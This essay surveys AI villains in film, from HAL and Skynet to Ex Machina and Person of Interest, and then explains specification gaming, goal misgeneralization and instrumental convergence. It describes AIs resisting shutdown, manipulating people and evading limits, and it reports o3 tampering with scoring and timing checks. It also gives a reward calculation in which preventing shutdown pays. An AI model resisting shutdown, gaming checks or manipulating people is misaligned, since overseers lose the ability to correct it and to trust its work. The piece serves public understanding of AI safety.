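In *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a Los Angeles Times profile by Hiltzik (2001), the computer scientist Douglas Lenat said, "No one ever told HAL that killing is worse than lying." He added that his team had told Cyc, the database of common sense he spent decades building. Cyc's staff typed in what they thought a computer should know about the world, and by 2001 they had entered more than 1.4 million assertions, which took an estimated 500 person-years. Lenat's other example was a household robot that has to know the relative value of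 a moth and a baby. People constantly make such comparisons without writing them down, so a list of them would be very long.

HAL may have an order to protect the crew. Garfinkel (1997), in *Happy Birthday, HAL*, a Wired article published for the computer's fictional birthday, states that its duties included protecting its passengers. The film gives this some support, because the television interviewer says that HAL's responsibilities include watching over the men in hibernation. The version of the puzzle with four orders and no ranking may therefore be closer to what is on screen. Garfinkel also doubts that anyone programmed HAL with a plan to kill the crew. HAL would have had to make the plan itself, using the same everyday knowledge it needed to look after them, such as the fact that people who die stay dead. In this account, HAL kills the crew to complete the mission that people gave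 it, and it never rejects its orders.

In Clarke's earliest draft, the computer is a robot called Socrates. When its designer asks it to turn off the oxygen to two hibernating men as a demonstration, it refuses and cites Asimov's First Law, an order that would have saved HAL's crew. In a later draft, a computer named Athena won't let Bowman leave the ship to retrieve a drifting antenna, because "Directive 15" forbids leaving the ship unattended. He has to reprogram it while the antenna drifts farther away. Like its namesake in *Tron: Ares*, this Athena does damage by applying a rule without exceptions.

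The puzzle explains why the crew's deaths would suit HAL, but not why it waits until they talk of disconnecting it. In the novel, HAL also dreads disconnection, which would mean unconsciousness, a state it finds unthinkable. In an essay on whether a court could hold HAL responsible, the philosopher Daniel Dennett treats this fear as a possible legal defense. He also considers insanity, brainwashing and duress as excuses. He argues that the threat of disconnection might justify self-defense, and that HAL might have believed the mission mattered more than any life. If he is right, the officials who gave the orders don't carry all the blame, because HAL had reasons of its own.

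### The scientists behind HAL

Marvin Minsky, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at MIT, advised Kubrick on the set, and the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, advised him on supercomputers. Good had already published a paper in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design still better machines. He called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The explanation that contradictory orders caused HAL's breakdown, however, comes from Clarke's novel.

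Clarke's novel 2001: A Space Odyssey includes the real scientists Minsky and Good, who discover in the 1980s how to grow artificial brains from neural networks using a learning program. Nobody can know the exact details of the brains that result. The novel's HAL learned English in what Clarke calls an electronic childhood and trained for its mission, so it is much closer to a learned system than the Master Control Program is. But its breakdown doesn't depend on how it was made, because a hand-written program with the same three orders would face the same choice.

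### *Colossus: The Forbin Project*

The order in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) contains no contradiction. Dr. Charles Forbin builds a computer to control the United States' nuclear weapons, and the president hands them over, reasoning that a machine without fear or anger will never start a war by mistake. The film adapts a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander.

Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and demands a link to it. The two computers start with simple arithmetic and within hours develop a language no human can follow. When the alarmed governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile at the other side. The governments restore the connection too late to save a Soviet oil complex. From then on Colossus rules by threat. It demands the death of Guardian's designer, keeps Forbin under constant surveillance, and detonates warheads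 in their silos when it discovers that engineers have been disabling them.

In its closing broadcast, Colossus says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war. This object is attained." By this reasoning, governments may start wars as long as they can make their own decisions, so the surest way to prevent war is to take those decisions away from them. Colossus can do this because it controls the missiles. It also promises to end famine and disease and predicts that people will come to love it, but Forbin says they never will.

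Forbin's team wanted peace because everything else they valued, such as governing themselves, depended on it. They mentioned only peace in their orders because nobody designing a missile system would think to tell it not to abolish government. The film is bleaker than *2001* because most people would have approved of Forbin's order, whereas HAL's superiors were foolish to tell a truthful machine to keep a secret.

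### *WarGames*

*Colossus* sold few tickets, but *WarGames* (1983) was a hit and led Ronald Reagan to question his generals about the security of their computers. The film opens with a surprise drill in which about a fifth of the missile crews fail to launch. The Air Force responds by replacing the crews with a computer, the WOPR, which has spent years simulating nuclear war to find out how to win one.

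David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, is searching by phone for a games company's new releases when he reaches the WOPR. He asks to play Global Thermonuclear War and picks the Soviet side. The WOPR's simulated attack shows up as a real one on the screens at the military's command center. The officers discover the mistake, but the WOPR keeps playing. It replies "What's the difference?" when David asks whether this is a game or real.

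In WarGames, when David asks the WOPR whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?" The reply accurately describes its situation. The WOPR receives positions and produces moves, and its work has never depended on whether the cities in a simulation have people in them. It has been ordered to win and has never needed an order about when to stop. After the officers decline to retaliate against the phantom attack, it locks them out and starts trying possible launch codes so it can fire the missiles itself.

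Stephen Falken, the scientist who designed the WOPR, explains that he never managed to teach it futility, the knowledge that there is a time to give up. His example is tic-tac-toe, which always ends in a draw if both players are careful. David and Falken get the WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and game after game ends without a winner. It then runs through every nuclear strategy it knows and finds no winner there either. It calls nuclear war "a strange game" in which "the only winning move is not to play", and offers a game of chess.

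Unlike most film programs, the WOPR learns on screen, and what it learns resolves the plot. Real programs have since mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves, so the method is sound. It is harder to believe that the WOPR could apply a lesson from tic-tac-toe to nuclear war. Tic-tac-toe is futile because each side can stop the other from winning, while nuclear war is futile because both sides lose. The WOPR can connect the two only because its simulations already score mutual destruction as a war with no winner. If Falken had given it a point for every enemy city destroyed, the same practice would have taught it to attack.

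### *I, Robot* and *M3GAN*

Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004) takes its title and the Three Laws, but not its plot, from Asimov. In the Chicago of 2035, robots are household appliances, and VIKI, the central computer of the company that makes them, obeys the same laws. VIKI uses the latest robots to impose a curfew and attack anyone who resists. It tells Del Spooner, the detective who confronts it, that people wage wars and poison the earth, so they can't be trusted with their own survival.

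VIKI's argument begins with the First Law's clause about harm through inaction. Humans constantly harm one another, so a computer that could prevent this and doesn't is breaking the law. The law also bans injuring a human being, which would rule out using force, so VIKI reads "a human being" as humanity in general. It can then injure some people to prevent greater harm overall. Under this reading, the law no longer protects any particular person, even though its wording is the same.

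Earlier in the film, an ordinary robot makes the same kind of calculation with nobody's freedom at stake. After two cars go into a river, the robot rescues Spooner instead of a twelve-year-old girl because he has a 45% chance of survival and she has an 11% chance. He has hated robots ever since. The robot broke no law, since it couldn't save both of them, but Spooner believes a human would have tried to save the girl.

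Asimov had worked out VIKI's inference in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which computers that manage the world economy start making small errors. The machines make these errors deliberately to deprive their opponents of influence or jobs, because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without the machines. The story's robot psychologist finds this reassuring. Proyas made a villain of a machine with much the same reasoning, chiefly by having it use force.

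At the other extreme, the order in *M3GAN* (2022) covers only one person. Gemma, an engineer at a toy company, takes in her orphaned niece, Cady, and gives her a prototype of a lifelike doll that learns from conversations with its owner. She tells the doll to protect Cady from physical and emotional harm. M3GAN kills a neighbor's dog that has bitten Cady, then the neighbor, and a boy who bullied Cady dies while running from the doll.

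As in the HAL puzzle before its fourth order, nothing in the instruction protects anyone else. The word "emotional" makes this worse, because Cady grows so attached to the doll that she becomes distraught when adults take it away. Anyone who tries to separate them, including Gemma, is therefore causing the kind of harm that M3GAN has orders to prevent. Gemma meant to describe a good companion, but in effect she also ordered the doll to resist removal.

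### Better orders or the off switch

A person is at fault in all five films, usually someone well-meaning whose orders left out something that seemed too obvious to mention. Real systems can also satisfy an instruction in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. The two remedies in the films are to give the program better orders or to turn it off, but the films differ on whether either would work.

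HAL's orders would have been easy to improve, since the officials needed only to tell the crew the truth. In the 1984 sequel, which comes close to testing this, astronauts reactivate HAL and at first lie to it about a maneuver that will destroy it, but HAL cooperates once Chandra tells it the truth. A better order for Colossus is harder to write. An order to "prevent war without taking power" would leave the machine to decide what counts as taking power, and it already controls the missiles. In *I, Robot*, the robots' inventor says that the Three Laws can lead only to revolution, and the help he leaves behind is Sonny, a robot able to disobey them. The film's solution, like that of *Tron: Ares*, is a machine with a conscience rather than better orders.

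Attempts to shut the program down also have mixed results. Bowman disconnects HAL with a hand tool. Forbin built Colossus without an off switch because an enemy could have used one, and the same defenses keep him out. The officers in *WarGames* could pull the plug, but the missile silos would then launch, on the assumption that an attack had destroyed the command center. Spooner has to inject VIKI's core with microscopic machines that destroy it.

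By the end of *M3GAN*, the doll is no longer following even a badly worded order. After Cady sides with her aunt against it, M3GAN announces that it is now its own primary user. It keeps fighting until Cady drives a screwdriver into its processor.

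## Films in which the program wakes up and defends itself

M3GAN declares itself its own primary user only near the end of its film. In another large group of films, the trouble begins with a similar moment, when a program becomes aware of itself and immediately wants things nobody asked it to want.

In the usual plot, a program grows, or people connect it to enough other machines, and it wakes up. When people try to switch it off, it strikes back or escapes. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which sorts real and imagined AI failures into types, claims that most shows about failing AI develop this theme and takes the *Terminator* series as the model. It then lists *Colossus* and *I, Robot* as variations, which is a little odd because *Colossus* came out fourteen years before the first *Terminator* film and its computer acts on an order to prevent war.

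A film about an awakening has more to explain than a film about a bad order, which has to tell viewers what the order was so they can judge whether the harm follows from it. The awakening film has to explain why the program woke, why waking made it want something, and why it wanted that in particular. Several of the best-known films leave out at least one of these explanations.

### Skynet

Skynet is the military computer behind the killer robots in James Cameron's *Terminator* films. It never appears on screen in the first two, so the audience knows only what the characters say about it, and the account changed as Cameron developed the story.

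In Cameron's treatment, or prose outline, for *The Terminator*, the computer in charge of the bombers and missiles "one day decided to have done with the folly that was Man". It wants to create real order and real intelligence, and it considers humans obsolete. It acts out of contempt, and nothing leads up to the decision.

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains the war to Sarah Connor while they hide from the police in a parked car. According to a draft script on the website Movie script stuff, he describes a new defense computer, "hooked into everything", and continues, "They say it got smart". He says it then saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The computer's motive here is fear rather than contempt, though nobody in Reese's account tries to turn it off. Reese is a poor witness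 because he was born after the war, admits that he doesn't know "the tech stuff", and is repeating what other survivors believe.

The attempted shutdown arrives in *Terminator 2* (1991), when a reprogrammed Terminator answers Sarah's questions. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) reprints the exchange as a case study for students. The sequence is:

1. Miles Dyson, an engineer at the company Cyberdyne, creates a revolutionary microprocessor.
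2. Within three years, Cyberdyne is the largest supplier of military computer systems. Its computers fly stealth bombers without crews, and their record is perfect.
3. A funding bill passes, and Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, replacing human decisions in strategic defense.
4. Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. Eastern time on August 29.
5. People panic and try to pull the plug.
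6. Skynet launches missiles at Russia, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in the United States.

The first three steps are quite reasonable. A machine performs well, so people trust it with more, until no human is left in the chain. The film also gives a reason for the last step, when Sarah's son John asks why Skynet would attack Russia, since the Russians are now friends.

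The film gives only a date and time for the fourth step, when Skynet becomes self-aware. It says Skynet learned at a "geometric" rate, but doesn't explain why learning would make it self-aware, or why this took 25 days. The precise minute makes the event sound documented, which may be why people remember it so well. The technology has no proper origin either, because Dyson develops it from the remains of the Terminator in the first film, which was Skynet's own weapon.

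The film also never explains why Skynet resists being switched off. Audiences hardly notice, because a person in Skynet's place would want to live. Software has no survival instinct unless something puts it there, but a program could resist shutdown without being self-aware. AI researchers call staying on an instrumental goal because it helps with almost any task, since a program that is switched off can't complete its task. Skynet could have resisted in order to keep defending the United States as instructed. The Terminator's account, however, suggests that self-awareness was the cause, since it puts the awakening immediately before the humans' panic.

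People who retell the story often mix the versions. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* gives the motive from the second film, in which Skynet attacks after seeing that humans plan to shut it down. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026), a commentary for policymakers, has Skynet attack before anyone in government realizes what has happened. This is close to Reese's account of a decision made in a microsecond, but in *Terminator 2* the operators do notice, and their response sets off the war. An attack that nobody notices in time suggests a need for better monitoring, while the *Terminator 2* version suggests a need for a way to switch the system off that it can't anticipate or block.

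### Ultron and the Entity

In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), Tony Stark, an inventor who fights as the superhero Iron Man, wants software that will protect the planet so that he and his fellow heroes can retire. He finds a design for a mind inside an alien gem, fails for days to make it work, and goes to a party while the computers keep trying. The program, Ultron, wakes in the empty laboratory, and JARVIS, Stark's existing AI assistant, tells him that he is a peacekeeping program. Within a minute or two, Ultron has looked through Stark's files and records of human warfare, grown agitated, and attacked JARVIS, who had suggested that he shut down for a moment.

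Ultron's hostility comes mainly from his assignment, since the threat of shutdown is too mild to be a likely cause. He is ordered to bring peace, sees that people keep fighting, and decides that peace requires the end of the Avengers and eventually of humanity. Up to that point, he reasons much as Colossus does. The awakening also gives him a personality, including a hatred of being compared to Stark.

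The heroes then use the same gem, together with what remains of JARVIS, to bring a second artificial being to life. He calls himself Vision, says that he is on the side of life, and helps to destroy Ultron. Vision is self-aware too, so self-awareness alone doesn't turn a machine against people in this film. The film offers a few possible reasons for the difference between Vision and Ultron, such as JARVIS's contribution, but doesn't settle on one. *Tron: Ares* has the same contrast between Ares and Athena.

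The Entity, the villain of *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), begins as a cyberweapon. American intelligence uses it against a Russian submarine, where it shows the crew an enemy vessel that doesn't exist. They fire a torpedo, which turns around and sinks them. Later the Entity spreads through the world's networks. As with Skynet, the audience learns secondhand that the program has become self-aware, in this case from officials at a briefing.

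The Entity's behavior would make sense even if it had never woken up. People built it to enter protected systems and deceive those who rely on them, and it keeps doing this on a larger scale. It also has a reason to protect its original source code, which lies in a sunken submarine, because whoever recovers the code may be able to control or destroy it. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, most governments want to control the Entity rather than destroy it, but Ethan Hunt, the agent played by Tom Cruise, trusts nobody with that much power. In *The Final Reckoning*, the Entity takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another and plans to survive the war in a secure underground archive. The films do not make clear what it wants from a world without people.

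### Ava passes her test

Unlike these films, Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014) gives its robot a reason to escape. Nathan, the founder of a search-engine company, invites a young programmer named Caleb to his remote house and asks him to judge whether a robot named Ava is conscious. Ava lives behind glass. During power cuts, when she believes Nathan can't listen, she warns Caleb not to trust him. She also asks what will happen to her if she fails the test, and whether anyone might switch Caleb off for failing one.

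Caleb learns the answer to Ava's question from Nathan, who plans to build another model after her and reuse her mind with its memories wiped. Caleb decides to help her escape. Nathan then reveals that he, not Caleb, was testing her. Ava's only way out was to make Caleb help her, and Nathan wanted to see whether she would use self-awareness, imagination, manipulation, sexuality and empathy to do it.

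Ava's attempt to escape is therefore what Nathan designed the test to produce. He didn't intend her to succeed, but his only safeguard was the locked doors, which Caleb has already reprogrammed. Ava and another robot, Kyoko, kill Nathan. Ava then leaves Caleb shut inside the house, although he poses no obvious danger to her, and takes the helicopter meant to collect him. Nathan's test rewarded her for winning Caleb's trust, regardless of what happened to him afterwards.

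Ava's education is also plausible. Nathan built her mind from his search engine's data, which he says shows how people think, and taught her facial expressions by secretly recording people through their phones. She therefore learned about people from what they do when they don't know anyone is watching. The film leaves open whether she feels anything. She passes Nathan's test by persuading Caleb, which she could do with or without an inner life. One of the last shots shows her at a busy street crossing, where she had told Caleb she wanted to go to watch people. She no longer has anyone to persuade, so the wish may have been real.

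### The programs that simply leave

In Spike Jonze's *Her* (2013), nobody threatens the program. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's letters, buys an operating system that names itself Samantha, and they fall in love. Samantha develops by talking, reading and working with other operating systems. When Theodore asks how many others she is talking to, she answers 8,316 and says she is in love with 641 of them. Soon afterwards, all the operating systems leave together. Samantha compares their relationship to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the words are far apart.

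As in the usual plot, the program in *Her* passes a threshold of ability, wants something of its own and leaves. But the film gives it no enemy, so it has no reason to hurt anyone. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* counts this as one of the least apocalyptic failures on screen and judges that most of the people involved change for the better. It is still a failure in the sense that customers lost an assistant they had paid for. Nobody at the company that sold the systems seems to have expected them to leave.

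### *Westworld* and *Person of Interest*

A television series has time to show an awakening in stages. The hosts of *Westworld* (2016 to 2022) are lifelike robots in a Wild West theme park, where paying guests may rape or kill them. Technicians repair the hosts and erase their memories overnight, and the hosts then repeat the same day. Robert Ford, one of the park's two founders, gives them small gestures that draw on the erased memories, and they begin to remember what guests have done to them. Ford has come to believe that suffering wakes the hosts, because they learn from it that the world is not as they want it to be.

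The hosts in Westworld begin to remember, then to compare, and then to wish for something else. This doesn't prove that suffering would make a machine conscious, but each stage gives a reason for the next. The sequence also gives the hosts a grievance that Skynet never had. By the time Dolores, the oldest host, shoots Ford in front of his guests at the end of the first season, ten episodes have built the case for revolt. She then kills many people who had little to do with the hosts' suffering, and the later seasons present her as less clearly justified.

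The story of Maeve, who runs the park's brothel, further complicates the idea of liberation. She persuades two technicians to raise her intelligence and plans a careful escape, then learns that somebody programmed her to escape. She follows the plan as far as the train out, but departs from her script by getting off and returning to the park to look for a host who once played her daughter.

*Person of Interest* (2011 to 2016) pays the most attention to how someone builds such a system. After the September 11 attacks, Harold Finch builds the American government a program, called the Machine, that monitors cameras, calls and e-mails to predict terrorism. He limits it severely. It gives its human operators only a person's Social Security number, so they must find out themselves whether that person is a victim or a killer. Flashbacks show that Finch destroyed dozens of earlier versions, including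 some that tried to deceive or kill him. He also makes the Machine erase its memories every night.

The Machine gets around the nightly erasure of its memories by setting up a company under a false identity and paying office workers to type them back in from printed pages. It has technically escaped one of Finch's limits, yet it keeps helping people, and the series treats the erasure as something close to cruelty.

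The Machine's rival, Samaritan, has the same kind of access without the limits. John Greer, a former British intelligence officer, believes that a superior mind should govern, and when Samaritan comes online he asks what its commands are. It manipulates markets and elections and has people killed if it considers them a threat to order. Samaritan doesn't have to wake up to become dangerous, because Greer wants it to rule. The Machine's restraint also puts it at a disadvantage, and it repeatedly loses to Samaritan in simulations run by Finch's team. Finch finally loosens its restrictions so that it can fight. The series never fully settles whether his limits made the Machine good or he was lucky with the version he kept.

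### Releases in 2026

The premise of *Mercy*, directed by Timur Bekmambetov and released in January 2026, doesn't involve a program waking up. A Los Angeles detective, played by Chris Pratt, finds himself strapped into a chair and accused of murdering his wife. He has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge, played by Rebecca Ferguson, or the court, which he helped promote, will execute him. The judge doesn't need to seize power because officials have already given it authority over life and death, and it endangers him by doing the job they assigned.

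Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, which reached American cinemas a month later, returns to the premise of Cameron's *The Terminator*. A man played by Sam Rockwell walks into a diner, says he comes from the future, and recruits customers to stop a rogue AI. Forty years after Cameron's film, audiences need very little explanation of a machine takeover, so a comedy can use it as a starting point for jokes.

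### What Skynet might stand for

In HIIG's *Terminator won’t save us* (2018), an article for a Berlin institute that studies the internet, Isabella Hermann argues that such films use technology to tell stories about people, and that those who look for predictions in them mistake their purpose. Hermann, a political scientist who specializes in science fiction, writes that humanoid robots often stand for people whom society treats as outsiders. She reads *Ex Machina* as a story of emancipation and *The Terminator* as one about the longing for a savior. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Terminator 2* notes that John Connor shares his initials with Jesus Christ, which slightly supports the second reading.

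Hermann develops the point about servitude in *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020). She thinks the threat in *Ex Machina* is an intelligent woman in a world run by men, and that Ava being a robot is secondary. She sees slavery and the history of colonialism and racial discrimination in the artificial workers of *Blade Runner* and the household robots of *I, Robot*.

Skynet has no face and isn't a domestic servant, so it needs a different explanation. Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, treats it as an image of oppressive systems that allow no opposition. Her best evidence is the 2020 television version of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which an AI named Indra runs the world government. In the novel, people run it. The fear of an unaccountable authority was already in the book, and the producers gave it a modern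 form. She suspects that a new film of Kafka's *The Trial* would likewise put an AI in charge of the court. The court in *Mercy* could serve as an example, though the film has a different plot.

Her argument also accounts for why these films skip how a program wakes up and why it wants freedom. If Dolores stands for an enslaved person, nobody needs to ask why she wants to be free, and a film that stopped to explain it would seem obtuse. The awakening is then the moment when a servant claims to be somebody. A writer can put it at 2:14 in the morning or have lightning cause it, since the story doesn't depend on the mechanism. Hermann writes that AI has to become "almighty, magical or mystical" to serve stories like these, which makes this fictional AI a poor guide to software that translates texts or screens job applicants.

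The argument suits *Westworld* and *Ex Machina* very well, and probably many of the films that Nadine Hammele classified as stories about an AI in danger from humans. It suits *Person of Interest* less well. The series is about government surveillance, but Finch's nightly erasures and restricted outputs are also ideas about how to control a powerful program, and they would be much less interesting as symbols of something else. *Terminator 2* falls somewhere in between, because its first three steps describe a believable way for an army to hand over its decisions. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) connects the original film to Ronald Reagan's presidency and his missile defense plan, a real proposal when the film opened.

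Hermann accepts that science fiction builds on actual technology and that one can read it as an assessment of technology's dangers. But she objects that this reading misses the main point and draws attention away from problems such as biased data in predictive policing.

Heffernan (2023) goes further in *Orga is not Mecha*, claiming in the subtitle that literal readings of fiction are damaging the world. She traces the idea of AI as an existential risk, or a threat to humanity's survival, to fiction. This account omits I. J. Good's 1965 research paper on ultraintelligent machines. Even if the fear did begin in fiction, it could still be justified.

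### People who take the films as forecasts

Many people treat these films as predictions, including James Cameron, who invented Skynet. *James Cameron Warns Military AI Could Trigger a Real-Life Skynet* (Kurko, 2025) reports his warning that putting AI into weapons systems could lead to a real apocalypse like the one in his films. Cameron's later opinion doesn't rule out Hermann's interpretation, but it makes it hard to call the literal reading a simple misunderstanding.

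In July 2026, after an AI system broke into another AI company's computers without being told to, Fortune (2026) wrote that Skynet "looks more like a forecast" than the speculation it had been in 1984. It also reported that July 22 had a new name, "Skynet Day". The same article compares the moment to the scene in *Jurassic Park* in which velociraptors work out how to open a door. Nobody thinks that film was a forecast about dinosaurs, so some of these comparisons may express alarm more than belief. An AI system can also carry out this kind of break-in without the awakening that defines Skynet's story.

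Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that pop culture has a "huge power" to shape people's thinking. Partnership on AI's *15 AI Movies to Add to Your Summer Watchlist* goes further, claiming that our ideas of what AI is and could become come from science fiction. Neither statement is a measurement. Hermann offers an anecdote about Aya Jaff, a German programmer who says that when people hear about her job, they imagine her building Hollywood robots that might take over the world. In fact, she writes programs for very specific tasks.

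Hermann doesn't deny that this happens, and she counts fictional AI among the stories that influence research, public acceptance and political decisions. She objects to the habit of reading the films this way. Surveys would be needed to establish how common that habit is. In *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, she cites a 2019 survey by Germany's computing society in which 76% of respondents knew the name of the Terminator. That gives an idea of the films' possible reach, but it doesn't show that respondents expect a war with machines.

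## How learned systems come to pursue goals nobody chose

A learned system can acquire a goal its developers didn't choose without becoming conscious or receiving a careless order. The scoring rule used in training may reward something the developers don't want, or the system may learn a way of scoring well that matches their wishes during training but not after circumstances change.

### The number that training raises

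In reinforcement learning, a system's way of choosing actions is its policy. Given a situation, the policy assigns a probability to each available action. Training adjusts the policy to raise a single number:

J(π) = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

The policy is π, and its overall score is J(π). The letter t counts the steps of a run, starting at zero, and r_t is the reward at step t. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a point at step 100 adds only 0.99^100, or about 0.37, to the total. The symbol Σ means adding up the discounted rewards from every step. E stands for expected value, the average over many runs, since luck makes the same policy score higher in some runs than in others.

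In this formula, r_t is only a stand-in for what the developers want, such as a tidy warehouse or a correct computer program, because it has to be a number that software or a human rater can produce. A good stand-in rises and falls with the real thing across all the behavior the developers thought of, but during training the system also tries plenty of behavior they didn't think of.

### Specification gaming

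Suppose developers train a simulated cart to deliver a parcel to a depot 20 steps away. The cart earns 50 points for the delivery, which ends the run. A cart that starts out moving at random would hardly ever reach the depot, so the developers add a checkpoint four steps along the route that gives the cart 3 points each time it passes. They forget to limit this reward to the first pass, so the cart can circle back and collect it again every four steps.

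A cart that does its job collects 3 points at step 4 and 50 at step 20. With γ = 0.99, its score is 3 × 0.99^4 + 50 × 0.99^20, or about 43.8. A cart that circles forever collects 3 points at steps 4, 8, 12 and so on. Those rewards form a geometric series that adds up to 3 × 0.99^4 ÷ (1 − 0.99^4), or about 73.1. Circling is therefore the higher-scoring policy of the two, even though the cart never delivers anything.

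| Discount factor | Score for delivering the parcel | Score for circling the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 43.8 | 73.1 |
| 0.95 | 20.4 | 13.2 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, delivery scores higher than circling, because circling depends on rewards far in the future, which now count for little. A setting that looks like a technical detail therefore determines whether the best policy makes the delivery. The developers could also keep 0.99 and raise the reward for delivery to 86 points, or have the checkpoint give its reward only once. Each fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem. Even at 0.95, though, training could still produce a cart that circles, because a cart that moves at random finds the checkpoint long before the depot, and each small reward makes the movements that led to it more likely.

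The best-known real case, published by OpenAI in 2016, is an agent trained to play a boat-racing video game with the game's score as its reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it, but the researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished, yet it scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

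In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, described a more recent case in which OpenAI's language model o3 was asked to make a program run faster. The model returned an answer that the scoring software had already computed, and it interfered with the timing, so it got credit for speed without writing a fast program. After a similar episode, METR's staff asked o3 ten times whether its plan had followed the user's intentions, and it answered no each time.

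That answer shows a difference between the two systems. The boat agent had no information about races beyond the screen and the score, so one could attribute its behavior to ignorance. A language model has learned from its training text what people usually mean by a request, and can describe it correctly when asked. If training has rewarded the model for passing the check, telling it more about the developers' intentions may not help much.

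### Goal misgeneralization

Even with a correct reward, a system can learn the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so there are no checkpoint rewards to exploit.

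During training, the researchers always placed the coin at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

"Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in every training level, so the reward did not favor either goal. Which one the agent learned probably depended on which was easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide feedback more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly care about other things, such as food and love.

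Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent in a new situation earns little reward but still acts capably, as if it were maximizing some other reward. An agent that blunders into a pit does not qualify, because it is not acting capably. To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. The path has probability p_agt(τ) if the agent is pursuing some reward, and p_dev(τ) if it is a mere device following an arbitrary rule. If p_agt(τ) is larger on average, the agent counts as pursuing a goal, so a goal in this sense is a pattern in behavior.

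A running agent can easily collect a coin by accident if the coin lies in its path, so counting coins alone can overstate how much the agent is pursuing them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study named after the game, an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved. But a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of levels, and the study attributes the trained agent's small advantage to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

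In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The training levels already varied widely in layout, but that hadn't helped. The developers had to vary the one feature that distinguished the goal they intended from the one the agent learned, so they had to know what the agent had learned.

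Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how hard it may be to guess what goal a system has learned. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not settled whether color or shape mattered, and a person thinking about lines might never have considered the question. In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up keys was always worthwhile. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had learned to pursue keys, which were originally useful only for opening chests.

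### Instrumental goals

The keys were useful for one particular task, but other means, such as staying switched on, help with almost any task. From this, Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that an advanced AI system pursuing a goal will tend to protect itself from harm, improve itself and acquire resources. It will also tend to protect its goal from being changed, because a later version with a different goal wouldn't pursue the present one. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design, unless the designers explicitly counteract them.

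*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) turned the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have the goals a wise person would have. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that, for a wide range of final goals, sufficiently intelligent agents will pursue similar intermediate goals. Together, the theses imply that a system with a harmless final goal can still be harmful. Marvin Minsky gave the example of a machine assigned to prove a famous mathematical conjecture. The machine might turn the whole planet into computers to help with the proof.

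The training formula can favor policies that avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent earns one point per step for useful work, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Working forever is worth 100 points, but if its operators switch it off after ten steps, the total is only about 9.6. A policy that prevents the shutdown therefore gains roughly 90 points, even though no points are given for survival itself. This calculation assumes that the agent has some action that affects whether it stays on, and that the policy takes account of this. Operators could also reward the agent for shutting down when they ask, but they would again have to choose the right number. If that reward is too high, the best policy is to get itself switched off as soon as possible.

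Critics have replied that the idea projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute by proving a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that lead from one to another. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave. A reward function gives every state a number, and a policy is optimal if no other policy scores higher under that function. They consider how many reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

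In a small example, an agent can enter the shutdown state or any of three rooms, and it stays wherever it goes. Assigning rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four places in every possible order gives 24 reward functions. Over a long run, the optimal policy is to go to the place with reward 4. That place is a room in 18 of the 24 reward functions, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for three quarters of them. With 999 rooms, it would be optimal for 99.9% of reward functions.

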